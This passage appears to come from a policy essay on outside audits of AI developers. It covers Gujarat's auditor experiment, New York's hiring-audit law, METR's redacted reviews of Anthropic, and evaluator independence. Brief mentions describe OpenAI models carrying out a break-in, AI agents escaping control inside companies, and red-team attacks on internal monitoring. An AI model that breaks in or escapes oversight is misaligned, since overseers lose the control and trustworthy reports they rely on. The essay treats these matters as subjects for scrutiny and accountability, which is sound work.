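The open letter came six days after Amodei's post, so it can't have caused the promises either, although years of similar demands from researchers may have shaped them. The letter could still have affected the terms. Transluce, for example, will document its conditions using AEF-1, the standard that the letter recommends. The effect of press coverage is harder to judge. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed five days before Reuters published its article, but the company may already have known that reporters were asking questions.

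The companies also had their own reasons to grant access. Both were preparing to go public, and investors are more likely to believe METR than a developer's account of itself. Some industry leaders also wanted developers to slow down together, which is difficult if no one can check whether rivals have done so. Cotra describes discussion of using outside evaluators for such checks. A company that wants its competitors evaluated may have to accept outside evaluation itself first.

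All these pressures pushed the same few companies in the same direction within a few months, so the evidence can't show how much each contributed. But the break-in doesn't seem to have determined how much access a developer gave, since OpenAI, whose models carried it out, gave less than Anthropic. OpenAI may have given less because it had more lawsuits to worry about, or Anthropic may have given more because Amodei had championed the idea and would have looked worse for retreating from it.

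## Why can an audit that a developer accepts still mislead?

An audit report can mislead the public even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the developer of the painkiller chatbot agrees to an outside audit of its medical safety. It hires a firm that approved its last three models and wants to be hired for the next one. It asks the firm to check only whether staff followed the company's own policy, which promises "appropriate" medical tests. The auditor finds that staff ran some tests and passes the company, but notes that none of the test questions mentioned alcohol. The company removes that note from the public report, calling it confidential. Readers learn that an independent firm found full compliance, while the chatbot keeps giving dangerous advice to one in ten people who mention drinking.

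### When the factory pays its own auditor

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat requires many factories to have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution every year, and the factories used to choose and pay their auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test another system in 473 factories.

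They picked 233 of the factories by lottery. Each got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The other 240 factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. In the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a factory met a limit it had broken. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully in the new one, so the old system's errors came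 largely from its incentives rather than from a few dishonest firms.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Gujarat's auditors were also measuring something that a second team could remeasure. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for measuring whether an AI model would resist human control, and AI evaluators could honestly disagree about it, whereas Gujarat's auditors were simply wrong.

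Auditors have an incentive to please the developers that choose them. Anthropic and OpenAI chose all of their embedded evaluators. The Illinois audit law forbids fees that depend on the result, but a firm that gives its client a failing result can still lose next year's contract.

### Audits that nobody can find

The public may learn little from a compulsory audit. New York City's law on hiring software, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who screen applicants with automated tools to get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it posts is very low, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

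For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. But the researchers couldn't conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no audit online might not use such software, or might have decided that its managers still make the real decisions. An employer whose audit had a bad result has a particular reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published audits may look better than a typical one would.

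The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Rejected applicants rarely know what software an employer used, so few would be expected to complain.

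Outsiders should find it easier to notice a missing audit under the Illinois law, because its thresholds are numerical and only a few companies exceed them. They have no such check on voluntary assessments. If a developer commissions three and publishes only two, the public may not know about the third.

### Rules and questions that the company chooses

Readers can still learn little from a published audit if the company decided what counts as passing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the policy changes since the previous report. The new thresholds may be better, since companies learn from experience. But an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its current policy would pass a company that had just raised a threshold so high that its models wouldn't reach it.

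A company can also narrow the question an audit answers. PwC approved Facebook's privacy program by testing the controls Facebook had described, and OpenAI's agreement with the Hugging Face investigators excluded the question of whether its safeguards were adequate. In both cases the outsiders could answer their questions correctly and still leave out what most readers wanted to know.

Cotra thinks checking companies' safety claims is premature. The claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove, and no company makes a set of claims that covers every important question about losing control of AI. An auditor could therefore confirm everything a developer says and still miss the largest risk. Cotra would prefer outsiders to form their own hypotheses about what might go wrong and look for evidence. This would probably uncover more, but it wouldn't always produce the pass or fail result that a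 customer or regulator wants.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's two recent reviews of Anthropic show what a capable evaluator can do under these limits. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer didn't intend). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

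Someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of this. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it may rise when the next model is more capable.

Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, but it had already left some examples out of the public version of its own report. METR read the omitted examples and concluded that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

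In its November assessment, METR set out to estimate how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix a dangerous model before a stronger one replaces it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks. It interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI.

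METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration.

Some of the evidence is public. METR found that a score combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4.

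The access also let METR check Anthropic's public wording. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but a reader could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3, and no outsider could have corrected that guess without the private report.

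According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic redacted parts of the assessment, including METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for information. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. That argument is stronger here than in most audits, because METR was studying what makes Anthropic's research fast. But Anthropic had said in October that evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions", and three weeks later the public received the conclusions without most of the best evidence.

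Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. METR said that in its early 2026 pilot with four developers, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. That study dealt with AI agents escaping control inside the companies, a subject that probably involved fewer secrets about how to train a better model.

### How much is a redacted conclusion worth?

A reader who can't see the evidence has to judge the evaluator instead. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and an evaluator then declares it safe. A strict evaluator might clear 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. The chance that the model is dangerous falls to:

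0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18

A lenient evaluator might also clear 90% of safe models, but clear 80% of dangerous ones too. The same calculation then gives 0.47, so the reader learns almost nothing from the verdict. Both evaluators publish the same verdict, so without the evidence the reader can't tell which one wrote it.

Bad news from a lenient evaluator is more informative than good news. If the evaluator calls the model dangerous, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 50% to 67%, because even a lenient evaluator gives that verdict more often for dangerous models than for safe ones. That is a reason to take METR's criticisms of Anthropic seriously. It is hard to say, though, whether the finding about research speed was bad news for the company. Rapid progress strengthens the case for tighter safeguards, but it also appeals to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to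 sell shares.

The redactions affect some of METR's conclusions more than others. All of its published calculations show some acceleration, so readers can be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress has sped up. The public evidence is also compatible with a speedup factor well below two, so readers have to rely more on METR's judgment for the size of the speedup, and almost entirely on it for the claim that no bottleneck is in sight.

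METR did a lot to help readers make these distinctions. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also disclosed that its team wasn't unanimous. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Evaluators can also show how a company's comments changed their work. After Anthropic planned changes to an earlier risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one in May, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could see what METR had thought before the company responded.

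### Who checks the evaluators?

Evaluators have tried to set their own standard for independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organizations, published AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page says Transluce founded and chairs the forum. Besides setting conditions on access and control over methods, AEF-1 requires that the developer have no organizational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must also disclose conflicts of interest, including shares in the developer or its competitors and staff who currently work for either. They can publish a completed checklist with each study so readers can quickly compare the terms.

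Researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the forum's members are independent at all. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that pay for evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil-company investors funded the groups that inspected oil companies, even through a charity.

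People involved with the forum replied by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in it:

- It asks whether staff work for the developer now, but not whether they recently did, have consulted for it or are discussing a job there. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks its authors about the previous 48 months.
- It forbids control by the developer but not by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them but could carry on.
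- Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- It can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

The gap on employment has already mattered. An evaluator on METR's November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR could truthfully answer "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. A coauthor of Transluce's study of chatbots and mental health had earlier consulted for OpenAI, whose models the study tested.

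METR disclosed the job talks in its assessment, so its own policy probably caught the conflict that the standard missed. The test under that policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the work materially less. Many outsiders would trust work less if it came from someone who might soon join the company under review. Disclosure lets readers allow for that person's temptation to favor the company, but it doesn't remove the temptation.

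Bak-Coleman shows that evaluators have close ties to the industry, but not that these ties have changed a finding. METR's *Updates* page lists exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and then OpenAI, and found new vulnerabilities in both. This is some evidence of independence. However, an evaluator could be frank about flaws that are easy to fix and gentler about ones that would delay a launch.

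The forum could easily close the gap on recent jobs by adding a question or two. Finding evaluators with no history in the industry would be much harder, because few people outside it know how these systems work. Charitable funding is also hard to replace. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which lets it refuse developers' money, but it has to answer questions about its donors.

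Cotra's case for publishing evidence is a better reply to Bak-Coleman than a longer checklist, because it applies however an evaluator is funded. It worked fairly well for the Hugging Face investigation, whose report described its evidence in detail, but it doesn't work for the redacted parts of METR's November assessment.

### Six remedies and what they cost

The table compares six ways to make an audit more reliable. Its dollar figures start from Brundage and colleagues' rough guess that a deep audit costs at least a million dollars.

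| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Auditors who depend on one client for their fee | About $10 million a year for one deep audit at each of ten developers, plus staff to manage the fund |
| Assignment by a regulator | Developers that pick friendly auditors or shut out critical ones | Expert officials, and delays while they find a suitable auditor |
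| Rechecks | Careless or biased work | Perhaps $200,000 per deep audit, if a second team repeats a fifth of it; more people would see company secrets |
| Fixed redaction rules | Developers that remove embarrassing evidence | A neutral referee's time, and some loss of commercial secrets |
| Auditor liability | Auditors who approve anything | Insurance and legal fees, which auditors would pass on; fewer firms willing to do the work |
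| Assurance levels | Readers who mistake a shallow audit for a deep one | Little for the label, but several million dollars a year for continuous checking |

The Gujarat experiment supports combining pooled funding with assigned auditors and rechecks of their work. Pooling alone would probably achieve less. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, started with money from the Frontier Model Forum. The fund would assess the forum's own members, so someone else would need to decide which evaluators to fund. Cost needn't be an obstacle, since METR's recent commitments alone would pay for dozens of deep audits.

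Having a regulator assign auditors would also best protect evaluators' future access, because a developer couldn't retaliate against a critical evaluator by excluding them from the next audit. AI evaluators are less interchangeable than people who sample factory smoke, so officials would have to choose at random among those with the right specialty. Officials can have political reasons to prefer a strict or lenient auditor, and random selection would limit the effect of those preferences too.

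A second team could fairly easily rerun a test or regrade a sample of transcripts without seeing the first team's marks. Rechecking a judgment such as METR's 80% would be harder. If two teams disagreed about it, readers couldn't tell from that alone which was wrong, but they would learn how much the answer depends on who gives it.

Redaction rules would have prevented some of the trouble with METR's November assessment. The parties could agree in advance which kinds of information the company may remove, have a neutral expert settle disputes, and give officials the full text. They could also set a date for publishing the removed passages, after rivals had caught up and the secrets had lost value. Mowshowitz thinks the redactions were acceptable in exchange for getting the report, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version. But a developer that loses control over publication might show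 evaluators less, so redaction rules work best alongside a legal right of access, which METR doesn't have.

Liability is the hardest remedy to get right. An auditor that could be sued for negligence would hesitate to approve a model it had barely examined. But no evaluator could pay for a catastrophe, and a small nonprofit might not survive even a lawsuit it won. Auditors might also protect themselves by writing reports so full of qualifications that nobody could act on them. Capping damages at several times the fee would keep some pressure on auditors without driving every small evaluator out of the field.

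Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At the second, they see more private information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second for the leading developers in the near future. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet technically or organizationally possible.

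The proposal also includes rules to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body would resemble the American board that inspects the auditors of listed companies. It would need government approval for its standards and enough experts who didn't already work for a developer or an evaluator.

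Giving each audit a level would show readers how deeply the auditor looked. This is useful because "audit" can mean anything from a document review to months inside the company. But the level would describe only the auditor's confidence. A reader's confidence also depends on how much of the evidence the company lets the auditor publish.
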